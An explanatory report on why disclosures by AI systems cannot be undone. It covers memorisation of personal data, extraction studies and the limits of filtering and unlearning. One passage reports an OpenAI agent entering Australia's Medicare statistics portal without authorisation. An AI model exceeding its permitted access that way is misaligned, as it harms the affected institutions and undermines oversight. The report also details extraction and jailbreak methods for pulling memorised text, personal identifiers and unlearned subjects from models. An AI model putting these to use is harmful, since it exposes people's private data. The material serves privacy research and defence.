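# Why private data and dangerous information cannot be recalled once an AI system discloses them

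## What does it mean to say that a disclosure cannot be recalled?

A disclosure occurs when an AI system passes information to a person or another system that should not have it. The information may be personal data, someone's confidential files, or technical detail that would help a person do serious harm. Developers can usually repair the system afterwards, sometimes within hours, but whoever received the information in the meantime still has it, and in that sense nobody can recall the disclosure.

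Suppose a health insurer runs a chat assistant that uses customers' files to answer their questions. A software fault attaches the wrong file to a conversation, and a man asking about a bill sees another customer's medical history, including her epilepsy diagnosis. He also sees her account password, which she once typed into a support message and never changed. He reports the problem, and the insurer's engineers fix the fault within the hour.

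From then on, the assistant shows her file to nobody else. This helps, because the same fault might have exposed thousands of customers by the evening. But the man still knows about the epilepsy. If he took a screenshot, he still has it, and the password in it still opens her account. If the engineers had needed a week, more strangers would have seen private data, but what he knows would be the same.

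### Three meanings of undoing

Undoing a disclosure could mean stopping the system from giving the information out, finding and destroying every copy already released, or making the information useless, so that it no longer matters who holds a copy. People confuse these when they say that a company has "dealt with" a leak, but a fix to the AI system achieves only the first.

A fix changes only the assistant's future answers. The stranger still has the information on his phone and in his memory, where the insurer's engineers can't reach it. The password is dangerous because the account still accepts it. A password is the standard example of revocable information: the customer can change it in a minute, and a competent insurer would force her to do so in the same hour as the fix. Because that change is made in the account system, it would make the password in the screenshot useless even if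 the engineers never found the fault in the assistant, but the customer can't replace her medical history in the same way.

### What a fix changes

The program behind such an assistant is a large language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, defines this as a model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as generating or summarising it. Developers gather much of this text, called the training data, from the internet, clean it, and run the model over billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. The weights hold whatever the model has kept from its training data.

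A model rarely reaches the public on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts several models behind a chat interface and adds web access and content processing. Some of the additions are safeguards. A safeguard is any training, filter or access rule meant to stop the model from giving harmful output. One example is a filter that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones.

A fix, or patch, is a change to the model, its filters or the surrounding software that stops a fault from recurring. In a withdrawal, the developer switches off the model or feature, or goes back to an earlier version. Fixes can be fast because they seldom require training a new model from scratch. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers therefore prefer to update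 the software around the model or train the existing model a little further. The insurer's engineers corrected the code that picks which file to attach and left the model's weights unchanged.

This assumes that the developer controls every running copy of the model. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. The developer therefore cannot even stop the copies already downloaded from disclosing the information again.

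### Why copies are hard to get back

Thomas Jefferson, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, argued that ideas are by nature among the things least suited to being exclusive property. The person who receives one "cannot dispossess himself of it", and the person who gave it has no less than before, just as a candle loses nothing by lighting another. Digital copying has both properties. The copy is as good as the original, and the original stays where it was. A hospital whose records someone has copied still has all of them, so unlike the owner of a stolen car, it has no missing property to notice.

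So the owner may never learn that a copy exists, let alone who has it. Logs of who opened which file are the usual defence, but they can fail. Many American patients read their medical records through MyChart, which is made by Epic Systems. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, citing the New York Times, reports that in some MyChart configurations someone could have viewed patient records without leaving a trace in the audit trail. Hospitals and clinics use MyChart to manage more than 320 million records, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026), which adds that Epic has not reported any attack or leak. Epic found the flaw by testing its own code with an Anthropic model. Because the flaw was in ordinary software, it is only weak evidence of how AI systems disclose information. But if an intruder had used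 it, the hospitals would have had no list of people to pursue.

The holder also may not know about every copy he has. The man with the screenshot may have a phone that copies every picture to an online account and to a tablet his children use. He could delete the copy he remembers in good faith and still leave the other two.

A holder who knows he still has a copy need not admit it. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, ask whether the recipient of an encrypted message can prove to the sender that he has deleted it, so that he could not read it even if he later got the key. Someone who returns a locked safe, never having had the key, proves that he has given up its contents. The recipient of an ordinary digital file can't prove this, because he may have kept a duplicate that decrypts just as well. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with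 certified deletion* (2020) explains that any certificate he offers shows at most that he deleted one copy.

Broadbent and Islam then get around this by using quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. The sender masks the message with random bits, encodes those bits in quantum particles, and mixes in check bits that only a different kind of measurement can read. To certify deletion, the recipient measures every particle the way the check bits require and sends back the result. That measurement destroys the bits masking the message. The proof uses the fact that, for n particles, the uncertainties about the two kinds of reading must add up to at least n, so a recipient who gets the check bits right must know almost nothing about the masking bits.

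It is a striking result and no help to the insurer. The recipient has to delete before he gets the key. If he has the message and the key together, the authors note, he can read the message and still produce a convincing certificate. An AI disclosure arrives as plain text that somebody has already read. By then one copy is in a person's memory, which nobody can search or wipe. (Memory is a poor store for a long technical document, but it holds a diagnosis very well.)

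In practice, organisations ask whoever holds the data to delete it. In 2026 an employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet with details of more than 3,100 patients to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The data went into an AI tool rather than out of one, but the problem of copies is the same. According to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach*, the hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the document from the tool's history, and asked the company running the tool to delete the data too. These steps were sensible, but whether they worked depends on the company's honesty and on how well it knows where its copies are. Encrypting the spreadsheet would have kept the company from reading it, but would not have let the hospital enforce its deletion, because a malicious server can always copy encrypted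 data undetectably, as *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) points out.

Trying to remove copies can also spread the information further. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Information hazards, and three routes out of an AI system

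The same paper defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads or could spread, will do harm or help someone to do harm. The word "true" matters because a true statement cannot be corrected, which rules out the ordinary remedy for a bad answer. A chatbot that invents a phone number or gives a recipe that fails may well do damage, but a correction can deal with the falsehood.

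Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen are dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a suitably prepared person to do harm. He also describes attention hazards. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and pointing out a potent one raises the risk even if every fact involved is already published. An AI system's answer can therefore disclose something even if the user could have found the same facts online.

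He also allows that other people's knowing something private may in itself infringe a person's privacy. If that is right, part of the harm to the insurer's customer was complete when the man read his screen, whether or not he ever uses what he read. Making the information useless can't undo that part of the harm.

AI systems disclose such information in three main ways. A model may reproduce memorised training data, such as a private person's home address when a user types her name. An assistant may show confidential material to the wrong person, as the insurer's assistant did when it opened the wrong file. A chatbot may also provide dangerous technical detail, such as the step a would-be poisoner could not work out himself.

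The insurer's case is invented, but hospitals, insurers and public administrations are showing interest in open-weight models, and a model used in such a place may receive several people's information through case files. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) describes tests of one candidate, the Swiss model Apertus v1.5, in which indirect requests drew out protected information despite instructions to keep it confidential. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program, trained for the research, that recovered full Social Security numbers from test agents running on two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are research demonstrations, which show that such leaks can happen but not how often they do.

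The routes also differ in who ends up with the copy. A customer who accidentally sees a stranger's file usually did not want it and may well delete it when asked. Someone who worked to get weapons advice out of a chatbot is less likely to delete it, because they wanted it. Getting copies destroyed is generally difficult, and probably most difficult when the information is most dangerous.

### The claim about fast fixes

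The claim is that disclosure is the clearest case in which fast patching offers almost no remedy, because a fix does not repair anything already disclosed. A fast fix may still prevent later disclosures, perhaps most of those that a slower one would have let through. The claim also does not imply that every disclosure is grave. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist.

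Calling disclosure the "clearest case" of an irreversible failure is the more ambitious part of the claim, because many other AI failures are irreversible too. If an assistant recommends a fatal dose and the patient takes it, patching the assistant won't help him. But a pharmacist or someone else can often catch a bad answer before it causes harm. The interval between a disclosure and the harm can be much longer, since the recipient may wait years before using the information, yet patching the system on the first day would not stop him.

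There are reasons to doubt the "almost no". Some leaked information can be revoked, although the remedy comes from outside the AI system. A fix can also stop a recipient halfway if he still needs the system to answer his next question. And if a fault would have exposed a thousand files over a week, fixing it within an hour spares nearly everyone. How much weight that deserves depends on whether one considers the people spared or the few whose files were exposed before the fix.

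Even a quick fix can come too late, because the exposure window runs from the time a fault can first disclose something until the fix takes effect for all users, and much of it can pass before anyone notices the fault. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, without authorisation. OpenAI detected this in August, Infobae reports, and Services Australia was notified on September 10 by an email to a general inbox. The Australian authorities saw no sign that the agent had consulted patients' records. If it had, even an immediate patch in August would have come about two months after the disclosure.

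## How do language models come to hold personal data, and how much can be drawn out of them?

A language model can reproduce a stranger's phone number because it is trained to predict text, and some text can be predicted only if the model has stored that text. Developers can collect the number along with the rest of a web page without deciding to keep it, and the training procedure treats it like any other string of characters.

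### How text ends up in the weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable, then does the same at the following position. The probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of these steps:

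P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given everything before it)

Training raises this product for the passages in the training data.

Language models predict most text from general patterns. "She unlocked the door with her" probably continues with "key", and a model can learn this from thousands of other passages about doors. But when a plumber's website reads "call Dennis on", followed by eleven digits, no general pattern predicts those digits. Training can make them more probable only by changing the model's weights in a way that is specific to this string, which is memorisation. One occurrence usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce the number. If the number also appears at the foot of every page and in forty trade directories, each occurrence pushes the weights in the same direction, and the model becomes more likely to reproduce it.

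Researchers can measure how much personal data models disclose by using real emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. About half a million of the emails are public, and a processed version is part of the Pile, a large dataset on which developers have trained several open-weight models. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) listed 86,689 email addresses that occur in both the public emails and the processed version, and counted how often each one occurs in the Pile. They then collected 315,000 outputs from seven models trained on the Pile and checked which of the addresses appeared at least once.

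| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share hardly changes up to 13 occurrences and then rises steeply. Phone numbers follow the same pattern, with the share rising from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur 46 times or more. An address can easily reach a high count without anyone intending it, because an email signature repeats it in every message its owner sends and every reply that quotes one. The risk from these models was small for most people in the collection but about one in four for a minority.

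Larger models also give out more personal data, presumably because they have more weights in which to store it. Makhlouf and colleagues sent 5,000 prompts per run to each of four Pythia models, which differ only in size and learned from the same text in the same order. The one with 160 million weights produced 6 real Enron addresses per run on average. The one with 1.4 billion, about nine times larger, produced 263, or about forty times as many.

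In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) included larger models from the same family. They compiled 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by hand, gave each model the text just before each item in the original document, and counted exact reproductions. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the items, or about 66, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Models trained for longer also memorised more.

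A prompt that contains more of the original passage usually helps an attacker extract the rest, because it leaves fewer possible continuations. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, used 200 tokens of the passage for this reason. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) But an attacker can sometimes extract personal data without any of the original text. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with six billion weights, an email template with every field empty. It produced an average of 374 distinct real Enron addresses over 5,000 prompts. Using the opening words of real training emails raised that only to 413. The empty template probably worked so well because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data. Real text made a bigger difference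 for phone numbers, recovering 180 compared with 76 for the empty template.

### One try or many

Researchers usually test for memorisation with a method called discoverable extraction (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*). They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, then give the model the prefix. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as extractable if the output matches the true suffix.

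The trouble is that models in ordinary use often pick the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a memorised phone number takes up ten tokens. The model gives nearly 100% probability to the right token in nine places, but in the tenth it gives the right token only 1%, because some other token is more common there. Greedy decoding never produces this number, so the standard test records it as safe. With random sampling, each query has about a 1% chance of producing it in full. The chance of getting it at least once in n queries is

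1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10 queries, 63% for 100, 95% for 300 and over 99% for 500. An attacker passes even odds at the 69th query.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of extraction over many queries. This takes no more computation than the old test, because multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance per query without anyone having to send 300 prompts. As Chen and Shokri state the definition in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, a sequence is (n, p)-extractable if the model generates it within n tries with probability p. The phone number above is (300, 0.95)-extractable, although a developer who checked it once would have judged it safe.

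An attacker who collects 500 answers can expect about five correct ones, and a wrong number with a more common digit may appear far more often. Checking the candidates, for instance by dialling them, is a nuisance, but without it he can't tell which number is right. The many-query figure is therefore closest to the real danger when the attacker can check candidates or doesn't mind bothering the wrong people.

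Chen and Shokri study these near misses by counting the positions in a suffix where the true token is not the model's first choice, which in the example is one position out of ten. About 90% of the training sequences they examined had at least one such position, so the standard test would have missed them. That figure includes sequences the model has hardly stored at all, such as those with seven wrong positions out of ten. More worryingly, their method recovered some ten-token suffixes in which one or two tokens were not the first choice. It compares the target model's probabilities at each step with those of a reference model, and favours tokens to which the target model gives an unusually large advantage, since this suggests that it was trained on them.

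An ordinary chat window is not enough for the attack. Chen and Shokri assume that the provider reveals the probabilities of the top 20 or so candidate tokens, as some commercial interfaces do, and they used prefixes of more than 100 tokens. An attacker could plausibly have such a prefix from a document with the sensitive part blacked out.

### From GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would reproduce personal information from its training data word for word. Nazare and colleagues credit that work with first demonstrating the attack. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Later chatbots also go through alignment, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions without doing harm, and some hoped this would stop models from reciting their training data.

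Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested this on commercial products. In work that first circulated in 2023, they developed two attacks that undo the effect of alignment and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other popular models. Alignment had changed what the models would normally output, but the memorised text was still in the weights. This limits what a quick fix can do. A developer who hears of such an attack can block the prompts it depends on, but another attack may reach the same text. (Whether developers can take the text out of the weights is a separate problem.)

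Researchers have recently extracted far longer passages from commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, on a measure of near-verbatim recall. Neither needed a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did need one, and then output some entire books almost word for word, with a score as high as 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and eventually refused to continue, in one case with a score of 4.0%.

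These results are strong evidence that production models memorise training data and that their safeguards don't reliably prevent extraction. They are much weaker evidence about private data, because a private person's address may occur on the web only twice. A famous novel probably occurs many times, in quotations and pirated copies, which would put it far beyond the last row of the Enron table.

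### Real addresses and plausible ones

It is hard to count how much personal data a model discloses, because text that looks like personal data may not be real. A model asked to continue a sentence that invites the reader to send an email will nearly always write something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address exists. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings formatted as email addresses, but only 27 of them matched the Enron addresses in its training data. It also produced 939 strings formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 matched.

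Mistaking a count of plausible personal data for a count of verified personal data can make a leak look far larger than it is. An earlier experiment with the same model and number of prompts reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers, without separating real ones from invented ones.

Verified counts also contain errors. Makhlouf and colleagues checked addresses only against the Enron emails and counted real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile as invented, so their figures are a lower bound on the real details disclosed. A model might also produce a real address by combining a name with the company's usual format. Makhlouf and colleagues count this as a leak because it discloses a real person's contact detail either way. That seems right as a measure of exposure, though it doesn't show that the model had memorised the address.

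The invented addresses give some protection to the people whose real addresses appear among them. Of the 4,963 addresses that GPT-J produced per run from the empty template, 374 were verified, or 7.5%. Such a list is of little use for reaching one particular former employee, but it is useful to a fraudster who wants to send everyone on it the same message, because messages to invented addresses cost him almost nothing. The protection also weakens as models grow. In the smallest Pythia model, 0.3% of the addresses were real, compared with 4.1% in the model with 1.4 billion weights.

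### How much of it is guessing?

If the prompt contains a person's name, a model can often produce the right email address without having memorised it, since many people simply use their name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that this explains most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. They measure how much of the answer is already present in the prompt. For a target s and a prompt p, the overlap is

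c(s, p) = length of the longest string that s and p share ÷ length of s

after removing punctuation and capitals. For email addresses they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two by length.

If an address is an eleven-letter name at Gmail, and the prompt includes that name and the word "email", then the prompt contains all eleven letters of the name and four of the five in "gmail". The overlap is (11 + 4) ÷ 16, or 0.94. A model that gets this address right shows that it can copy a name and pick a popular provider.

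Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, with up to 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens preceding each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2%. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 0.90 for addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it missed. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a prompt that contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension one or two digits away. When the researchers kept only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

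For their best evidence, they collected 16,826 further examples, removed any address that occurred in the training data, and ran the same test. At each level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often on these as on the training examples. Since a model can't have memorised an address that wasn't in its training data, guessing is enough to explain success at that rate.

This is a strong objection to any leak count in which the prompt names the person, but it doesn't refute the Enron result. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J on Enron emails and again found higher overlap for the addresses it got right (0.77 on average) than for those it missed (0.55). But the template with which Makhlouf and colleagues extracted 374 addresses contained no names, so the model had nothing to copy. It could have made up a plausible employee's name and applied the company's format, but then we would expect rarely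 mentioned employees to turn up reasonably often. Instead, the rate for addresses that occurred 50 times or more was about 160 times the rate for those that occurred once. Memorisation explains this much better, even if in some cases the model had memorised the name and worked out the rest.

Luo and colleagues also asked their models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without giving any names. They report that the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. These made up less than 0.3% of the candidates, and they call the leakage negligible. The rate is negligible, but the number of people affected may not be. However, some of the addresses belong to public inboxes, and some of the phone numbers could be accidents, because a random number in the right format sometimes belongs to somebody.

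The filter for overlap also excludes a large part of the data one would want to protect, because most people's addresses contain their names. The paper also acknowledges that it didn't try specialised attacks or look at personal data that enters a model after the main stage of training.

Nazare and colleagues used translation as another way to separate memory from guessing. They translated English web passages that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers into French, German, Italian and Spanish. A search for 600 of the translations found no exact match online, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data. The models still produced many of the right answers. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 328 email addresses from the English prompts and 227 from the Spanish ones. GPT-J, trained mostly on English, produced 726 from the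 English prompts and 108 from the Spanish ones.

The authors conclude that a model can disclose in one language facts it memorised in another. Guessing could explain some of this, because a name stays the same in translation. Twitter handles, which often resemble names, transferred best, with Llama 3.2 3B disclosing 501 from the Italian prompts and 548 from the English. Phone numbers transferred worst. GPT-J produced 495 from the English prompts but only 18 from the French, roughly as expected if the English successes depended on memorised wording and a name gave no help.

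But another result in the same paper suggests that guessing doesn't explain all of the disclosures. When the researchers reworded the prompts in English while keeping their general meaning, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. If the models were only guessing from clues in the prompts, the drop should have been smaller, unless the rewording also removed the clues. So some of the data does seem to be stored together with its original wording, and a privacy test that uses only one language and one wording will miss some of it.

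When models are given only an ordinary person's name, more of what they produce is guesswork. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats personal data in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value, such as a name, "residence" and a town, that someone can recover by querying the model. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool that tests 50 such properties, and 303 residents of the European Union tried it on themselves with GPT-4o. For 11 of the properties, the model's answers were right at least 60% of the time.

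PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports accuracies of 94.4% for sex or gender, 82.9% for sexual orientation and 74.3% for eye colour. But a first name usually indicates a person's sex, and answering "heterosexual" every time would be correct for most people. The researchers point out that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, although brown is the most common eye colour in the world. The worldwide comparison isn't quite the right one for Europeans, because blue eyes are common in several European countries and a surname can suggest which country a person comes from.

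Other results in PPC Land's account also suggest inference rather than memorisation. Accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones, even though people with rare names should be easier to single out. It was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national background, and 28.4% among the others. Date of birth, which a name can't reveal, was among the properties with the lowest accuracy. However, memorisation could explain why accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had made visible online and 32.2% for facts they had not, though people may also be more willing to post the kinds of facts that are easy to guess.

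Once a stranger has read a correct phone number, it can't be recalled, whether the model memorised it or guessed it. The distinction does affect how the problem can be fixed. Removing Dennis's number from the training data would stop a model from memorising it, but a model could guess a particular woman's nationality from her surname even if the training data contained nothing about her. A guess can also disclose less. If someone typed in her full name and got back the obvious Gmail address, he learned little that he couldn't have written himself.

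### When the facts were already public

Nearly all the data in these experiments came from public sources. Anyone can download the Enron emails, and the passages that Nazare and colleagues used came from web pages. One could object that a model discloses nothing by repeating such material, because anyone could have found it with a search engine.

Dennis the plumber wants people to have his number, so a chatbot that gives it out helps him. Participants in the study by Staufer and Morehouse were mostly untroubled by their own results too. According to PPC Land, they regarded 87% of the outputs as no violation of privacy and only 4% as a violation. They had mostly picked mild properties, and fewer than 3% of their choices were phone number or medical condition, two of the properties that most worried people in an earlier survey. Although they saw few violations, 72% wanted to be able to have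 such data corrected or erased.

The objection is weaker for data that was public only for a time. Staufer and Morehouse note that web collections include material that people shared by accident, temporarily, or when they had different expectations of privacy. A woman who posts her address on a forum and deletes it the next day may succeed in removing it from the web. But if a crawler copied the page in between, the address can enter a model's training data, where it will remain after the page is gone. If the model then gives the address to a user, that is a new disclosure, and there is no link the woman can ask to have taken down.

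It also doesn't cover what people type into chatbots. Users paste in medical records and payslips that were never public, and developers may use these conversations for further training. Luo and colleagues left out later stages of training, and the tests on Enron emails and web pages can't show how much of this private data a model would give out.

Another reply is that gathering scattered facts under one name is itself a harm. An old address, a photograph of a front door and a complaint about night shifts may each be harmless where they are, but together they can show a violent former partner where someone lives and when she's out. Each fact was available before, but he would have had to know it existed and take the time to find it. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) treats this kind of aggregation by language models as a privacy risk in its own right.

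Makhlouf and colleagues give an example of how personal details can be inferred without memorised data. Someone posts a few lines about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, the price of tea and snacks, a crowded mall before the evening prayer, and watching the Asian Games after school in 2010. A reader could conclude that the writer lives in Qatar, is probably a Muslim man, and is around thirty. A patient investigator could always have worked this out, but a model does it in seconds for anyone who asks and can repeat it for every account on a forum.

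The reply is limited as an argument about memorisation, because an assistant that searches the web can assemble a profile even if its weights contain none of the facts. Keeping personal data out of training would therefore remove only part of the danger. But the assembled profile is still new to the recipient, and once he has read it, taking down one of the original pages doesn't remove that page's information from his copy.

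Regulators have had to decide whether a model "holds" personal data at all. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations that no longer refer to specific people. The 0.2% in the first row of the Enron table suggests that this may be close to the truth for most people in a training set, but it is hard to maintain for the owners of the 1,843 Enron addresses that a model reproduced exactly. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data cannot automatically be treated as anonymous, according to PPC Land.

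The legal answer will change little in practice for GPT-J and the Pythia models, because they are open-weight models that people have been downloading for years. Even if an Enron employee persuaded every website to take the emails down, anyone with a copy of GPT-J could still run it and might get her address.

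## Can personal data be removed from a model that is already in use?

Suppose a woman posts her address on a forum and deletes it the next day. A year later, a chatbot gives the address to someone who types in her name, and she asks the developer to remove it. The developer can probably stop the chatbot from showing the address within hours or days by filtering its answers. Removing the address from the model's weights is harder. The cheaper methods often leave traces of it, and retraining the model without her post is reliable but costs far too much to do for one person. None of these methods changes copies of the old model that other people already have.

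### Filtering the output

An output filter for personal data can use a list of blocked strings, such as a person's address, or a pattern that matches anything formatted like a phone number. If an answer matches, the filter removes the string or replaces the whole answer with a refusal. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still generates the address before the filter blocks it.

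Filtering takes little work because nobody has to train anything, but a filter tends to be either too narrow or too broad. One that looks for her exact address may miss it in another spelling. One that blocks every phone number would stop the chatbot from giving out Dennis the plumber's, which he wants people to have. If the developer blocks her name, the chatbot can no longer discuss anyone else who shares it. The developer also has to keep some record of her address to recognise it, even though she asked for it to be deleted.

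In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists output filters among the measures a developer can take (EDPB, 2024). It also warns that controls on a model's output may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter.

The EDPB suggests that developers also let people report memorised data and how to reproduce it, so that developers can repeat the leak and test ways to remove the data from the model itself.

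### What unlearning is meant to achieve

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, set out the standard definition. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares probabilities:

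Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ F] + δ

Here S is the full training set, U is the part the developer wants to remove (her forum post), and S∖U is everything else. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the original model and A(S∖U) is a model trained without the post. Ā is the unlearning procedure. It takes the data to remove, a trained model, and T, any extra information the developer stored to help with removals. The right-hand side has ∅, the empty set, because there is nothing to remove. F is any collection of possible models, ∈ means "is in", and Pr is the probability of ending up with a model in that collection. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε and δ are small numbers that set how far the two sides may differ. The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped.

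Suppose F is the set of all models that respond to her name with her street, and training without the post produces such a model 1% of the time by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning may produce one at most about 1.2% of the time. Exact unlearning sets ε and δ to zero, so the two probabilities must be equal, while approximate unlearning allows a small difference.

A model can meet this standard and still reveal her address. It might infer the address from other facts, as a model never trained on the post could. Another website may also have copied the post. If U doesn't include that copy, a model trained without U will still learn the address from it, and the unlearned model may match that model perfectly.

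For language models, the definition is mostly an aspiration. Lu and colleagues note that researchers have no efficient methods proven to meet it unless the loss function is convex, which means roughly that the model's error has a single valley for training to find. A large language model's loss function is not convex.

Lu and colleagues also argue that the definition is too strict, because it protects against an attacker who knows all the remaining training data. For example, a developer might train a model on 1,000 files picked at random and discard the rest. If someone asks to have one of those files deleted, the developer retrains on the other 999. Neither the new model nor the stored files reveal anything about the deleted file, yet the method fails the definition because starting over would have meant picking a full 1,000 files. Lu and colleagues propose protecting only against what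 an attacker could get from the system itself. That seems sensible, but their algorithms are for classifiers that can work from a small part of their data, whereas a language model learns from nearly all of its text.

### Approximate unlearning

Most approximate methods adjust the existing weights with a little more training. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training procedure on the unwanted text, so each adjustment makes the next token of her post less probable. Others train the model to refuse questions about her. Both approaches take a small fraction of the computation that retraining would, but they can make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

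The developer has to remove enough without removing too much, and this is difficult to judge. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several unlearning methods on image classifiers, which are models that assign pictures to categories. One network, retrained from scratch without the pictures to be removed, still labelled 73.3% of them correctly because it had learned from similar ones. An unlearned network should match that figure, but after gradient ascent, one of the methods compared, the network labelled only 60.4% correctly. With a different type of network, gradient ascent erred in the other direction, scoring 69.8% where the retrained version scored 59.2%. The first unlearned network's unusual errors could reveal which pictures the developer had removed, and the second had probably kept part of what it learned from them.

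*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a much larger comparison, found the same inconsistency. It tested 23 unlearning methods, 21 of them approximate, on six kinds of removal task for image classifiers. Even methods that had won an unlearning competition worked well on some tasks and poorly on others.

Language models trained to refuse questions about people who asked for removal can reveal who those people are. If a chatbot answers questions about a hundred residents of a town, or at least guesses, but refuses for one, the refusal identifies that person. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. Their program builds a pool of candidate names and a set of standard questions, then picks the most informative combinations. Once it knows whom or what the developer removed, it uses the same questions to reconstruct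 the removed prompts. In tests of three unlearning methods on three language models, it identified the removed subjects with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the prompts.

The attacker needs the data that stayed in the training set, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. He recovers the questions rather than the answers, so he wouldn't get the woman's address this way. But he would learn that the model once had an address for her and that somebody wanted it removed, which is useful to a stalker. Au and colleagues add that earlier attacks, which start from a known question, have recovered some of the removed answers.

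Research on image generators also suggests that approximate methods can hide information without removing it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, describe earlier work in which further training of an "unlearned" generator brought the removed concepts back. A developer who unlearns her address in March and updates the model in June would therefore have to test for it again.

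### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning usually means retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text, such as a post containing someone's address. If the developer found every copy of the post, nothing in the new weights comes from it. For a large model, retraining takes weeks or months, so a developer could at most collect deletion requests and handle them together when training the next model. Until then, the old weights still contain the address.

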